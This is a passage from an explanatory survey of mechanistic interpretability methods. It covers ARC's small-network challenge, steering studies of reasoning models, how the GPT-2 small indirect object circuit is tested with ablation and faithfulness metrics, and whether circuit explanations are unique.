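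Checking every wedge doesn't scale, because the number of wedges grows exponentially with the length of the calculation. For the 432-weight network, ARC looked for features instead. One neuron holds the largest number so far, excluding the latest, and another holds how much the latest number raised that maximum. Others track the maximum with one recent number left out. ARC used features like these to build a network by hand that reached 99% accuracy, but it couldn't match most of the trained network's neurons to the handmade ones. Eleven of the sixteen neurons remained largely unexplained, and ARC had no estimate of accuracy that could compete with sampling.

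Two readers took up the challenge. *Okay, you successfully nerd-sniped me into interpreting the model :)* describes four neurons using the largest number so far, the second largest, and how long ago the largest appeared. This description explained about 99% of the variation in the neurons' activity, but the reader had only partly worked out how the weights produce that activity and had not looked at much of the rest of the network. The second reader, Keane, found that almost any ablation badly hurt accuracy and that the memory follows a spiral whose angle encodes position. Another commenter asked Keane to use this to estimate accuracy, deriving the correlations from the weights instead of just observing them. Keane made further progress but wasn't sure it was what the commenter had asked for. No full solution appears to have followed.

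ARC has since made more progress on untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) describes a method that beats sampling on wide networks with random weights by tracking how each layer's weights transform the distribution of inputs. That year ARC also opened a public contest to improve its algorithms for such networks. Random weights contain no learned mechanism, so these results don't yet meet the AlgZoo challenge.

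### Looking under the light

Critics of toy tasks think researchers study them because they are easy to explain, even when the researchers' real questions are about something else. Modular addition has an exact mathematical structure, so there was a neat explanation to find. There may be no equally neat explanation of what determines whether a model is honest with a user.

This objection is strong against anyone who cites modular addition as evidence that networks in general are understandable. The researchers picked a task that was likely to have a clean solution, so their success is weak evidence about tasks picked for other reasons. The objection is weaker against using small models to test methods, and Google DeepMind itself thinks that work on models far from future systems matters mostly for what it teaches about methods. AlgZoo is also evidence against the assumption that small problems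 are easy. By ARC's standard, researchers have searched for the mechanism in a model with 432 weights and have not found all of it.

ARC goes further and calls full understanding of these networks "practically a prerequisite" for the ambitious programme, because large language models can easily do the same tasks. That doesn't quite follow, since a large model may find the second-largest number in a way that is easier to understand than the method of a network that has to do it with only sixteen neurons. Keane's ablations are consistent with this concern, because nearly every neuron mattered.

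Researchers who study only a small model may also see a weak version of the behavior that interests them. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) tracked attention heads that attend to the previous token in Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. In the larger models, this attention appeared earlier in training, grew faster and reached a higher peak.

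ARC's new executive director bets in *Returning to ARC* that a search process like the one that trains networks could also find explanations for them, so ARC does not plan to work up from 432 weights to billions by hand. The bet depends on explaining a behaviour being not much harder than finding it through training, which the director thinks is less than 50% likely. The director gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. But the director also expects that if the bet fails, there is a significant chance of learning so within 6 to 12 months, and such early feedback is one of the main advantages of a small question.

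### From a vague question to the word "Wait"

A narrow question does not need a small model. Venhoff and Arcuschin compared a reasoning model with its base model, the same model before reasoning training. They began by asking what reasoning training teaches, which no single experiment could answer. Sentences beginning with "Wait" pointed them to one behaviour, backtracking, which *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) defines as abandoning the current approach and exploring another.

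They could now test whether the base model can backtrack when somebody writes "Wait" for it, and a failure would be easy to see. If the model had continued with the same approach, they would have known that it lacked the skill. It did fairly well, so they could go on to test whether training had mainly taught the model when to backtrack.

The full test appears in Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*. They used a small sparse autoencoder to sort the sentences of each reasoning model into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result, and trained a steering vector for each category. The base model then wrote the solutions. Where the two models disagreed about the next token, the reasoning model's activations selected a category, and the matching vector steered the base model. The score was the share of the accuracy gap that this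 hybrid closed:

gap recovered = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning model − base)

On one set of school maths problems, a base model with 32 billion weights got 69.5% right, the hybrid 95.5% and the reasoning model 97.2%, so the hybrid recovered about 94% of the gap. Across three sets of maths problems, hybrids recovered an average of about 76% of the gap for four models trained to reason by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own successful attempts. These hybrids steered only about 5% to 12% of tokens. Hybrids recovered an average of 11% of the gap for four distilled models, which had learned by imitating another model's written reasoning.

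Controls on two of the reinforcement-learning pairs support the main result. The hybrids recovered about 77% of the gap with the right categories, but only 20% to 28% when the researchers chose categories at random. When random directions replaced the trained vectors, the hybrids did worse than the base model alone. The test doesn't isolate timing, because the researchers trained the vectors to predict the reasoning model's next tokens, so the vectors may also carry some of that model's skill. Venhoff and colleagues also acknowledge that the figure for distilled models might be low because their method failed to find good vectors.

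Other evidence suggests the difference is real. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied a distilled model based on Llama-3.1-8B. They found a direction in the base model's activations that, when added to the distilled model's, made it backtrack more. Neither this direction nor one taken from the distilled model had that effect when added to the base model. The base model represented something relevant but did not use it to backtrack. In the hybrid test, the same pair of models recovered almost none of the gap.

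The first answer, that training teaches a model when to use skills it already has, held up well for one kind of training and badly for another. The small question was useful partly because the follow-up question had a numerical answer, which revealed this difference. A more general study of how models reason could easily have missed it.

### What would show that findings transfer

The best evidence that a finding from a small model holds in a larger one would be a correct prediction written down before anyone examined the larger model. It would specify which components should do the same job, which ablations should disrupt it, and which unusual inputs should make the model fail. Unusual inputs are especially important because many mechanisms give the same answers on ordinary ones. In a modest example, Gao and colleagues predicted bracket errors from a sparse circuit and then also found them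 in dense models.

Researchers who claim that a finding transfers also have to specify what stays the same. In Trott's study, attention to the previous token developed very similarly across random seeds (training runs from different starting weights), but the heads responsible appeared in less consistent locations. A finding about when a mechanism forms may therefore transfer even if a finding about which head performs it does not.

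The modular addition finding has passed one test of this sort. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric identities in a diffusion model (a type of network that generates images by removing noise) trained to do the sums with pictures of numbers. The finding therefore transferred to a very different architecture, but only on the same task. Even within this toy problem it does not always carry over, because *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that changing the training settings can produce a different mechanism.

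Researchers need to test methods separately. They could rank several methods on small models, where they can check the answers, and see whether the ranking holds on large ones. Barez and colleagues report that researchers have adapted steering vectors and some other techniques from transformers to other architectures, with varying success. This shows that the techniques can be used on other architectures, which is a weaker result than showing that a ranking from small models holds on large ones.

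To judge whether complete explanations are feasible, researchers need to measure how fast the work grows with model size. ARC explained a model with 10 weights completely but one with 432 only partially, and GPT-2 small has about 124 million.

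## How circuit claims are tested

Researchers test a proposed circuit by ablating parts of the network and seeing what the model can still do. The usual test case is the circuit that Wang and colleagues proposed for the Mary and John sentences, because they published a detailed mechanism and three criteria for judging it. Researchers were still testing that circuit in 2026, and they found several of its weaknesses only by devising new tests.

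### The indirect object circuit

The proposed algorithm finds the names in the sentence, discards any name that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains. Wang and colleagues attributed these steps to 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads. Each head counts as part of the circuit only at certain token positions, so the circuit covers about 1.1% of all combinations of head and position. The table uses the running example, which begins "When Mary and John went to the store" and ends "John gave a drink to". The "S" in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject, John.

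| Group | Heads | Where they act | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | "went", just after the first "John" | Record that the token before was "John" |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | The second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and signal that the name has occurred before, and where |
| Induction heads | 4 | The second "John" | Attend to "went" and produce the same signal by another route |
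| S-inhibition heads | 4 | The final "to" | Read this signal and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | 3 | The final "to" | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Backup name movers | 8 | The final "to" | Copy the name if the name movers are missing |
| Negative name movers | 2 | The final "to" | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |

Wang and colleagues found these groups by working backwards from the output with path patching, a version of activation patching that changes a head's output only along chosen routes. To find the heads that write the answer directly, they ran the model on a normal sentence but replaced one head's contribution to the logits with what it would have produced on a sentence with three unrelated names. The other heads still received that head's real output. Three heads caused a large drop in the logit difference, and they called these the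 name movers. They then looked for earlier heads that affect where the name movers attend, and continued back to the names themselves.

They also tested the proposed roles. If the name movers copy names, passing a name's representation through a name mover's weights should favour that name. The name was among the top five resulting tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. For the S-inhibition heads, they built sentences that separated the identity of the name to avoid from its position. Both signals affected the name movers, and position mattered more.

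If, as the account holds, the model picks out Mary by detecting that John is repeated, then repeating Mary should cause errors. Wang and colleagues inserted sentences like "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, and the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4%. This is good evidence for the algorithm but little evidence about which heads carry it out. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit.

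The MLPs were left running in all of these experiments. Ablating any one MLP after the first did little damage, but ablating all of them after the first made the model unable to do the task. The circuit therefore describes what the attention heads contribute when the MLPs are intact, and the MLPs' own contribution is still unexplained.

### Backup heads and self-repair

Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers to make sure they had found every head of this kind. To their surprise, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads, the backup name movers, had taken over the copying, which is an example of self-repair.

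Suppose a group of heads adds 3.0 to the logit difference, and later heads add an extra 2.8 when that group is missing. Ablating the group then lowers the logit difference by only 0.2, hiding most of the group's contribution. Path patching avoided this problem here because it measured what each head sent directly to the logits while the later heads behaved normally.

Before the ablation, four of the eight backup heads already behaved much like name movers, two attended equally to both names, and one mostly copied the first "John". Wang and colleagues guessed, but did not test, that the compensation comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network so that it learns to work without them.

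### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

A circuit is faithful if the average logit difference with only the circuit intact is close to that of the whole model. For the 26 heads, the gap was 0.46, compared with the whole model's logit difference of 3.56, so the circuit kept 87% of it.

Many later studies also subtract what a fully ablated network scores, since a circuit deserves no credit for that. The normalised score is

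F = (m_C − m_0) / (m_M − m_0),

where m_C is the circuit's average, m_0 that of the fully ablated network and m_M that of the intact model. With invented values of m_M = 3.5, m_0 = 0.5 and m_C = 2.9, F is 2.4 / 3.0 = 0.80. Dividing 2.9 by 3.5 would have given 0.83. A circuit with m_C = 4.1 gets F = 1.2, which means that it prefers the right name more strongly than the model does. That makes it a worse match than a circuit with F = 1, despite the higher number. Scores above 1 can arise when the ablation removes components that work against the answer, such as the negative name movers.

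Completeness requires the circuit and the model to score similarly when the same components are removed from both. For every subset K of the circuit C, |m(C∖K) − m(M∖K)| should be small, where M is the model, m is the score, and C∖K means C without K. Suppose a model has two identical routes to the answer, each of which gives a logit difference of 3 with or without the other. A circuit with only one of the routes is perfectly faithful. But when that route is removed from both, the circuit scores 0 and the model still scores 3, which shows that the circuit is missing the other route.

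Because 26 heads have too many subsets to test them all, Wang and colleagues tested random subsets and whole groups of heads, and found only small gaps. They then ran a search that added heads to K one at a time to make the gap as large as possible. It found a gap of 3.09, or 87% of the model's full logit difference, so the circuit is incomplete. Most of the subsets from this search combined heads from several groups and had no obvious interpretation.

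Minimality requires every component v in the circuit C to be needed. For each v, there should be some set K of other components in C for which |m(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − m(C∖K)| is large. K is removed first because v may matter only once its substitutes are gone. All 26 heads passed, but removing some of them changed the logit difference by little more than 1% of the full model's logit difference.

Wang and colleagues compared their circuit with a smaller one that left out the backup and negative heads. The smaller circuit's faithfulness gap was 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit, so it would have looked better if judged on faithfulness alone. Testing random subsets was enough to show that the smaller circuit was incomplete.

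### Choosing what to ablate and what to put in its place

A researcher can replace an activation with zero, with its average over reference inputs, or with its value on another input, which is called resample ablation. For the Mary and John sentences, that other input is usually one of the three-name sentences that Wang and colleagues averaged over. Averages and resampled values both keep whatever is constant across such sentences, while setting the activation to zero removes that as well.

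Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) explain in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that the choice of ablation method changes the task the circuit has to perform. Mean-ablated heads can still convey that a name should come next, because that is true of every reference sentence, whereas under zero ablation the circuit has to compute this itself. The paper's example is a tiny transformer that was compiled from a program, so its mechanism is known. One connection carries only the position of each token. Every input has the same positions, so resampling leaves this information unchanged, and the circuit needs to include the connection only under zero ablation, which removes the information.

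Researchers also choose whether to ablate the circuit or everything outside it. Ablating everything outside the circuit tests sufficiency, or whether the circuit can do the task alone. Ablating the circuit tests necessity, or whether the rest of the model can do the task without it. If a model has two redundant routes, each is a sufficient circuit, but neither is necessary. When a task needs two parts working together, both are necessary, but neither is sufficient alone. Researchers cannot distinguish these cases if they report only one kind of ablation.

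### Causal scrubbing

All of these tests check only which components matter, so a circuit with the right 26 heads could pass even if the description of what each head does is wrong. Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, also tests the description.

Suppose a researcher claims that the S-inhibition heads pass on only the position of the repeated name. Their output on the Mary and John sentence should then be interchangeable with their output on "When Alice and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a book to", where the repeated name is also the second one mentioned. In causal scrubbing, the researcher makes such swaps for every part of the explanation at once, choosing at random among inputs that should be equivalent if the explanation is right. Parts that are irrelevant under the explanation can receive activations from any input. If the model's performance drops,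 the explanation is incomplete. Performance should drop somewhat in this example, because the heads also pass on which name to avoid.

One component can affect the output by several paths, so the full method gives each path its own copy of the component and its own replacements. Miller and colleagues point out that the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, which often makes the test impractical. A vague explanation also passes easily, so a good result is impressive only if the explanation was specific. If a researcher claims only that each component depends on the entire sentence, the test allows no swaps between different sentences, and the claim cannot fail.

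### The published circuits in 2024

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) re-examined well-known circuits using statistical tests for three properties a perfect circuit should have. The equivalence test checks whether the circuit and the full model are about equally likely to get the higher score on a random prompt. The independence test removes the circuit and checks whether the remaining network's scores are statistically unrelated to the full model's. The minimality test looks for unnecessary connections by comparing the effect of removing each one with the effect of removing a random, presumably useless path added to the circuit.

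Two circuits compiled from programs passed all three tests. A small transformer's circuit for continuing repeated text passed two, and a circuit for completing Python documentation passed only the minimality test. The indirect object circuit failed all three, as did another GPT-2 small circuit, which picks a plausible end year for a sentence like "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19".

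These tests are very strict. A circuit whose logit difference was slightly below the model's on every sentence would fail the equivalence test even if it always chose the same name as the model. In an easier test, the indirect object circuit was significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's connections, so it is clearly not an arbitrary piece of the network. But Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of its connections, and about half of the year circuit's, with little effect on faithfulness. A circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests when they find no significant evidence against it, so passing means less than it seems to. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the tests miss a real fault.

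Miller and colleagues listed six choices in designing an ablation experiment and found that seven earlier studies had each used a different combination. The indirect object circuit's faithfulness score of 87% changed with nearly everything they varied, including whether they ablated components or the connections between them. Replacing activations with resampled ones gave lower scores than replacing them with averages. Scores were higher when the averages came from larger reference sets and when the sentences named the giver before the recipient.

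The circuit's score, its logit difference as a percentage of the model's, also depended on whether researchers averaged before or after computing the percentage. Suppose the model's logit differences on two invented prompts are 4.0 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3.0 and 0.5. Averaging first gives 1.75 / 2.05, or 85%. Computing the percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 500%, which average 288%. Wang and colleagues had averaged first. The circuit matched the model well on average but poorly on many individual prompts. Miller and colleagues found some prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent, and scores varied widely even within the middle half of the prompts.

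### When a patch creates its own effect

Patching a whole head or layer can change several kinds of information at once, so researchers also patch a single direction within an activation. To patch along a unit vector v, they replace the activation h with h + (v · h′ − v · h)v, where h′ is the activation from the other input. A popular method, distributed alignment search, trains v so that the patch changes the output as desired.

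Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that a patch of this kind can succeed without finding anything the model uses. Their toy network turns an input x into three hidden numbers, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third, so its output equals x. The first number has no effect on the output, and the second could affect it but is always zero, so all the information travels through the third.

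Suppose we patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which ignores the third number. The hidden activations are (5, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 1). Their difference along v is 4/√2, so the patch adds (2, 2, 0) to (1, 0, 1) and produces (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the patch had transferred the input, but the patch used the variation in the first number to switch on the second, a pathway that is dormant in normal operation.

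The same thing happened in GPT-2 small. Makelov and colleagues used pairs of sentences with the two names in opposite order to train a direction in an MLP layer that plays almost no part in the indirect object circuit. Patching along this direction removed 46.7% of the logit difference, but patching the whole layer increased the difference by 8%. They then removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the output. The effect should have stayed the same if the model really used the direction, but it fell to 13.5%.

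In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected that intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet this definition of an illusion. They attributed the practical cases to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions. Makelov and colleagues had already conceded part of this for the toy network. Rotating its three hidden coordinates makes the illusory direction the one that carries the signal, so which direction counts as real and which as dormant depends partly on the choice of coordinates. They think the distinction is firmer in a transformer, where such a rotation would have to mix separate components.

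The dispute has since moved to the more measurable question of why a trained direction often changes the output more than copying the entire activation does. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) proved in *Whose Effect Is It?* that when an activation is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of the parts approximately add up to the effect of the whole. If the whole moves the answer by 1 and one part moves it by 3, the rest must move it by about −2. In one of their examples, a direction in the last activation before the output had almost exactly three times the effect of the whole activation.

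The usual training objective rewards ever larger effects, so training finds parts like this. Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the objective, training the patch to match the effect of changing the whole input, and most of the excess disappeared across fourteen models. They recommend reporting the effect of the whole activation next to that of any trained direction. If the direction has an effect but the whole activation has none, the direction is not evidence that the network uses that location. This comparison would have caught the MLP case but missed the toy network, where the illusory direction and the whole activation have the same effect, so it cannot replace experiments on what the direction does.

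### Errors that disappear in an average

GPT-2 small almost always gives Mary a higher logit than John, so nearly every test of the circuit has used sentences the model gets right. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (September 2026) tested it on the model's mistakes. They generated 100,000 sentences and found 884 in which the model gave the wrong name the higher logit. They then used mean ablation to check how often four circuits gave the same answer as the model. Wang and colleagues had found one of the circuits by hand, and search algorithms had found the other three.

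| Circuit | Same choice when the model is right | Same choice when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 26 heads found by hand | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | 98.3% | 11.4% |

There are only two names to choose from, so guessing at random would match about half of the model's errors. The hand-found circuit matched far fewer because it performs the task better than the model it is supposed to explain, usually giving the right answer where the model gave the wrong one.

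The hand-found circuit rarely matches the model's errors, but an overall average barely reflects this. The circuit agrees with the model on 99.5% of 99,116 correct answers and 15.2% of 884 errors, which gives 98.8% agreement across all 100,000 answers. Agreement would have been 99.5% if the circuit had matched every error and 98.6% if it had matched none. The average logit difference is no more sensitive. If the model scores −0.5 on each error and the circuit scores +0.5, the errors shift the overall average by less than 0.01. The circuit's normalised faithfulness in this study was 0.956.

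Zhang and colleagues tested whether circuits often fail to reproduce the model's errors because those errors are close calls, which any small disturbance would flip. They compared the errors with correct answers on which the model had been equally undecided. On the indirect object task, the hand-found circuit still matched 94.9% of these correct answers but only 14.8% of the errors. Close calls explained much more on multiple-choice science questions. For Llama-3.1 on the harder set, one circuit matched 80.0% of all correct answers but only 46.7% of the comparably close ones, below its 54.9% on errors. In the Python documentation task, one circuit matched errors slightly more often than correct answers, so the large gap on the indirect object task does not hold for all circuits.

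Giving errors more weight in the search algorithm increased matches on errors but lost many more matches on correct answers. When errors made up half of the training weight, ACDC's agreement on them rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, and its agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. For 100,000 sentences, that means matching about 245 more errors and about 7,600 fewer correct answers.

Adding heads chosen to reproduce the model's errors worked much better. Zhang and colleagues searched for such heads among those the original circuit had left out, then tested the enlarged circuit on 26,000 new sentences. Its agreement with the model rose from 14.2% to 75.1% on the model's errors and fell from 99.3% to 98.9% on its correct answers. This meant matching 137 more errors and 106 fewer correct answers. Random additions with the same structure matched between 17% and 41% of the errors. Biasing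 the original circuit towards the repeated name matched 20% for the same loss of correct answers, so the added heads did more than make the circuit wrong more often.

They also traced part of the cause. In "Courtney gave a bone to", the added heads let the word "bone" influence the S-inhibition heads, and the name movers then copied the wrong name. Replacing the object's contribution with that of "snack" corrected 107 of the 137 new errors, but 68 of those corrections disappeared when they held the S-inhibition heads' output fixed. This fits Moghadasi and Ghaderi's finding that GPT-2 small fails on most sentences about "the keys", although they counted failures differently. The original circuit may miss these errors because its ablation averages over sentences with different objects, which removes most of what the omitted heads convey about the particular object.

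The repair adds about 62 head outputs per sentence to the circuit's original 26. Someone who wants to know how GPT-2 small usually finds the recipient may reasonably prefer the smaller circuit, provided they say it explains only the usual case. A safety researcher usually wants to know why a model did something wrong, and the smaller circuit leaves out the part relevant to that question.

### When the better score belongs to the worse circuit

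Search algorithms use faithfulness to choose between circuits, so it matters whether the score ranks them correctly. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (October 2026), Geng, Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of circuits of equal size. Their faithfulness score was based on how closely a circuit's output probabilities matched the model's. On separate prompts, they measured how often each circuit gave the same answer as the model or, for the task about years, a valid answer. They counted a pair as misranked if the circuit with higher faithfulness did worse on this second measure.

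They ran four search algorithms on four tasks with published circuits, including the indirect object task. With resample ablation, the circuit that behaved worse got the higher faithfulness score in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the algorithm. Most of these errors were small, with the higher-scoring circuit worse by an average of 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points. One point is about three answers out of 300, because each of the 100 test prompts was run with three ablations. Zero ablation was less reliable, and for circuits from one algorithm it misranked 42.9% of pairs, by an average of almost 12 points.

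Searching did not cause the misranking. When Geng and colleagues made pairs by swapping components in and out of published circuits, 4.4% to 7.8% of the pairs were still misranked under resampling. Misranking also occurred in ten small models with known mechanisms.

They attribute this to context distortion, in which ablating everything outside a circuit also changes the inputs to the components inside it. For instance, a name mover reads a residual stream that many other heads have written to. If most of those contributions now come from another sentence, the name mover computes something it would not have in the intact model. A circuit whose components still work with the substituted inputs may then score higher than one that is closer to the real mechanism but depends on the original inputs.

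To test this, they took 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the intact model's signals outside the circuits, leaving the circuits unchanged. In 96 pairs, they found a set of signals that reversed the ranking when restored, both on the prompts used to find the set and on new ones. In 60 pairs, it was enough to restore about 5% of the groups of connections, typically the inputs to a single component.

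This is good evidence that context affects the ranking, but the experiment isolates the cause less well than the 96 makes it seem. Geng and colleagues chose pairs that were misranked on both sets of prompts and tried up to 50 random restorations for each. With that many attempts, some restorations might reverse a close ranking for other reasons. It would help to know how often the same search turns a correct ranking into a wrong one. Geng and colleagues also acknowledge that restored signals may supply information the circuit cannot compute, so restoring them can help diagnose a misranking but is not a better way to score circuits.

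Their yardstick also has problems. It measures a circuit's answers under resample ablation, so context distortion can affect it as well as the score being tested. It also doesn't account for how confident an answer is. Suppose the model gives Mary 51% and John 49%. A circuit that gives Mary 49% and John 51% almost perfectly copies the model's probabilities but has the wrong answer. Another that gives Mary 90% and John 10% has the right answer but greatly overstates the model's confidence. The yardstick ranks the second circuit higher, while faithfulness ranks the first higher, which is the better ranking in this case. Some of the misrankings may be disagreements of this kind. Geng and colleagues accept that matching answers does not establish a shared mechanism, and claim only that faithfulness can fail as a guide to behaviour.

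### What a careful circuit paper now needs

Recent papers often report several checks together. Khadka (2026, *MechRL*) trained an agent to find circuits in GPT-2 small and then tested it on new behaviours. The circuit it found for choosing "he" or "she" had a normalised faithfulness of 0.997 and contained all seven components that earlier researchers had named. Ablating the circuit reduced faithfulness to about zero, and random circuits of the same size also scored about zero. These checks support the claim that the circuit is sufficient and necessary for the behaviour on the tested prompts. Recovering the known components adds some confidence, but only to the extent that the earlier circuit is itself reliable.

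The other claims need other tests:

| Test | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| Ablate everything outside the circuit, and report the spread over prompts as well as the average | The circuit is sufficient for the task, given what the ablation leaves in place |
| Ablate the circuit, and compare with random circuits of the same size | The model relies on these components in particular |
| Remove the same components from circuit and model, searching for the most damaging choice | The circuit includes the backups and alternative routes |
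| Remove each component, with and without its likely substitutes | Every component contributes |
| Swap activations that the explanation treats as equivalent, and some that it does not | The components have the proposed roles |
| Compare a trained direction with the whole activation at the same place | The direction's effect is no larger than the network's own |
| Report agreement separately for the model's correct answers and its errors | The circuit accounts for the model's behaviour, including its mistakes |
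| Predict failures on new kinds of input before running them | The explanation holds beyond the prompts used to build it |

Each result also depends on the ablation, so researchers have to report which activations they replaced, what they replaced them with and how they computed the score. Repeating the main tests with a second kind of ablation shows whether the conclusion depends on that choice. For the model's errors, Zhang and colleagues recommend reporting the number of prompts in each group and requiring the circuit to give the same wrong answer as the model, since a different wrong answer would suggest a different cause.

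## Whether a behaviour has one correct explanation

Researchers usually test whether a proposed circuit is good enough, and less often check whether a different circuit, or a different description of the same one, would have passed the same tests. An explanation is identifiable if the available evidence can rule out its rivals. If it isn't identifiable, more evidence of the same kind won't help, because the remaining rivals predict it too. This matters to anyone who wants to know what the network will do on unusual inputs, or which part of it to change, though it may not matter to someone who only wants to predict behaviour that the rivals all predict.

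### Matrices or cosets

In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) begin their case for common standards with a dispute between two teams. Each team published a peer-reviewed account of how small networks trained on group composition perform the task, and the two accounts conflicted.

A group is a set of operations in which doing one after another always has the same effect as a single operation in the set. The 120 shuffles of five cards form a group. The network receives two shuffles, a and b, and has to output the shuffle ab, which has the same effect as b followed by a. Clock arithmetic, which Nanda and colleagues had explained with rotations, is a simpler case of the same task.

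Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network turns each shuffle into a matrix and multiplies the matrices. Mathematicians call such an assignment a representation if multiplying the matrices matches combining the shuffles. The network then scores each candidate answer c by

tr(ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c)⁻¹),

where ρ(a) is the matrix for a, and tr adds up the numbers on the diagonal. The simplest matrices of this kind have five rows and five columns, with a 1 in row i and column j if the shuffle moves the card in position j to position i, and zeros elsewhere. The score is then the number of cards that end up where they started if someone undoes c and performs ab. The right answer scores 5. A wrong answer scores at most 3, because no shuffle leaves exactly four of the five cards in place. The networks use more compact matrices, but the principle is the same.

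Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, reverse engineered networks that combine shuffles of five or six cards, and described the computation as a sorting process. With five cards, the 24 shuffles that move the first card to the third position form a coset, one of five equal blocks that make up all 120 shuffles. If b moves the first card to the fourth position and a moves the card in the fourth position to the third, then ab (b followed by a) belongs to this coset, and the network can rule out every answer outside it. After enough sortings of this kind, only one answer remains.

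The same weights can support both accounts. In the simple matrices above, the entry in row 3 and column 1 is 1 for exactly the 24 shuffles in that coset. A neuron that tracks this entry is both reading a matrix entry and detecting a coset, so observing the neuron cannot settle which description is right.

*Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2025) found both accounts partly right. The networks do use representations, but they compare them with sets of vectors that the shuffles only rearrange, and these sets produce the cosets. The researchers then used their account to prove a minimum accuracy for each network from its weights. For shuffles of five objects, this calculation was about three times as fast as trying every input, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Neither earlier account gave them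 a useful guarantee.

Like ARC's challenge, this test measures an explanation by what someone can calculate with it. Both sides already expected neurons to correlate with matrix entries, so the test was more decisive than another such correlation would have been. It did not fully settle the disagreement, because more than half of the networks had no guarantee that strong.

### Several explanations that pass

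Sometimes the rivals survive every test a researcher has chosen to run. Consider a network that should answer "yes" when exactly one of its two inputs, x and y, is on. It has two hidden neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(x + y), h₂ = ReLU(x + y − 1)

The output is h₁ − 2h₂, and anything above 0.5 counts as "yes".

| Inputs on | h₁ | h₂ | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| One | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
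| Both | 2 | 1 | 0 | No |

On one reading, the network adds its inputs and keeps the last binary digit, with h₁ as the count and h₂ as the carry. On another, it uses logic rather than arithmetic, with h₁ meaning "at least one input is on" and h₂ meaning "both are on", and it outputs "yes" when h₁ is true and h₂ is false.

The second reading treats h₁ = 1 and h₁ = 2 as interchangeable, which activation patching can test. Copying h₁ = 2 into a run with one input on gives an output of 2, which is still "yes". Copying h₁ = 1 into a run with both on gives −1, which is still "no". All the other swaps are also consistent with both readings. A researcher who recorded the raw output could tell the readings apart, because only the first predicts the change from 1 to 2. Whether the explanation is unique therefore depends partly on what the researcher requires it to predict.

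Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) looked for such ties systematically in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They trained very small networks on logical functions and enumerated the possible explanations. Researchers in the field usually either find a circuit and then interpret it, or propose an algorithm and then look for it in the network. The study tried both strategies, and each gave many valid answers. Several circuits made no errors, one circuit could have several interpretations, and several algorithms matched the causal structure of the same network. The number of valid explanations grew dramatically with network size. The study left open whether the problem persists beyond toy models. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) later studied that question in language models in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*.

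Causal abstraction is the formal theory behind many patching experiments. Under this theory, an algorithm describes a network if some map connects the algorithm's variables to the network's activations so that changing a variable has the same effect as changing the matching activations. Researchers usually use only linear maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if any map is allowed, every algorithm describes every network, under fairly mild assumptions. In one experiment, they perfectly matched an algorithm for the Mary and John task to language models with random weights, which cannot do the task.

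This is possible because a complicated enough map can do the computation itself. A perfect match is therefore informative only if the researcher has good reason to assume that the network represents information in the simple way the map requires. Lan and colleagues conclude that auditors should examine such assumptions as well as scores. An obvious control is to run the same procedure on an untrained network, since an explanation that fits random weights equally well reveals nothing about what the network learned.

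### Circuits as statistical estimates

Researchers can't list every explanation of GPT-2 small, but they can repeat an analysis with small changes and see how much the circuit changes. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) does this for three standard tasks and three models. It treats a circuit as an estimate from a sample of prompts, like the average height of a population estimated from a few hundred people.

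For a connection e, the quantity measured on one prompt is

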